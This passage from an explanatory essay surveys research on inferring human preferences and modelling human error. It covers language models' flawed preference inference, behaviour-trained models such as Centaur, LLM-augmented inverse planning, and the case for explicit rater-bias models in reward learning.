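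Language models can also fail at the basic step of inferring a preference from a choice. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a Qwen model about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who likes money would make that choice, so it reveals almost nothing about which currency people prefer, but the models went on to favor Tenits. The prompt also mentioned that people treat the currencies differently, and this wording may have influenced the models. In another test, the models read research summaries that described loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, as a bias. They showed more loss aversion when the summaries described a stronger bias.

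### Models trained on human choices

Researchers can train a language model directly on what people do. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, learned from more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. It often predicts choices better than models designed for a single experiment.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 models smaller than Centaur on the same data. On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter version of Centaur. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 beat the best model without that training. Predicting raters' errors would therefore require data from people doing that kind of rating.

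An assistant also needs to know what mistakes a particular person tends to make. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behavior in another, using data from 591 people who each did several of 12 tasks, including one on choices between earlier and later rewards. When the model predicted choices about risk and delay from behavior in a different kind of task, its loss was 0.720, compared with 0.802 for Centaur and 0.735 for an ordinary Qwen model. People's habits do carry over between tasks, but the gain over the ordinary Qwen model was small.

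None of this separates people's values from their mistakes. Oh and Gobet write that such models explain nothing about how people make choices and are mainly useful for estimating how predictable behavior is. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step toward "a unified model of behavior sans cognition." In 2015, Christiano expected that ordinary progress in AI would make human behavior fairly predictable but leave open the question of what people want.

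A more promising use of language models draws on what they have learned about how people judge one another. Most would probably say that Fred wants to quit, because people who write about addiction usually say that addicts do. A language model could thus supply the shared assumptions that Mindermann and Armstrong found that behavior alone does not provide. It would also reproduce people's blind spots, probably closely, given the 0.97 correlation.

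*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines language models with inverse planning. A language model proposes preferences a person might have and estimates how likely each action would be under those preferences. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference as the person walks between restaurants, some of which are closed. The structure is similar to the 2016 model's, but a language model replaces the hand-written planner.

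### Who uses the work

The Oxford project has influenced research on preference inference far more than the training of commercial models. Shah and colleagues cite it as an example of correcting for known biases, and Liu and colleagues cite the 2015 workshop paper for the idea that people trade accuracy against mental effort. Both groups, like Lang and colleagues, cite the project to support a point about human choice, and none of the three uses its planner to learn what real people want.

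It did better at teaching, which was one of its aims. Kumar reports that Evans wrote the online book partly to reach people with mathematical and programming skills who had not worked on AI safety, and that Stuhlmüller planned to teach from its library at a DARPA summer school in August 2016. The book still appears on reading lists and in papers about newer modeling languages.

Its influence on related research is harder to measure, because the Oxford team and other researchers both drew on Joshua Tenenbaum's work. Tenenbaum helped to develop inverse planning, wrote the 2010 study of preferences with Evans, and later co-wrote the paper on limited planners with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. That line of work might have continued without the Oxford papers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the central idea to language models, treating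 them as the imperfect decision-makers.

### Was the neglect a mistake?

Developers of the first reward models had good reason to leave out explicit bias models. Raters could see whether a robot had done a backflip, so their errors were mostly small, and a bias model would have added assumptions that nobody could check. Developers could also reduce errors without modeling them, by giving raters better explanations or checking answers automatically.

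The case for doing without explicit bias models is weaker for language models, because their raters often cannot tell whether an answer is true. Collecting more comparisons does not correct an error that most raters share. Christiano described the general problem in 2015, but Lang and colleagues' model of raters' beliefs did not appear until 2024. In the seven years after the 2017 paper, the standard formula for human error hardly changed, although the tasks became much harder to judge.

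In addition, most of the reasons for neglecting explicit bias models concern a more ambitious project than correcting raters. Writing down every way people fail to pursue their values may be hopeless, but questions with known answers can show how raters go wrong in one subject. By Christiano's own standard, a simple error model can work in a narrow enough domain. Judging answers to school-level chemistry questions is probably narrow enough, though judging a plan for a city is not.
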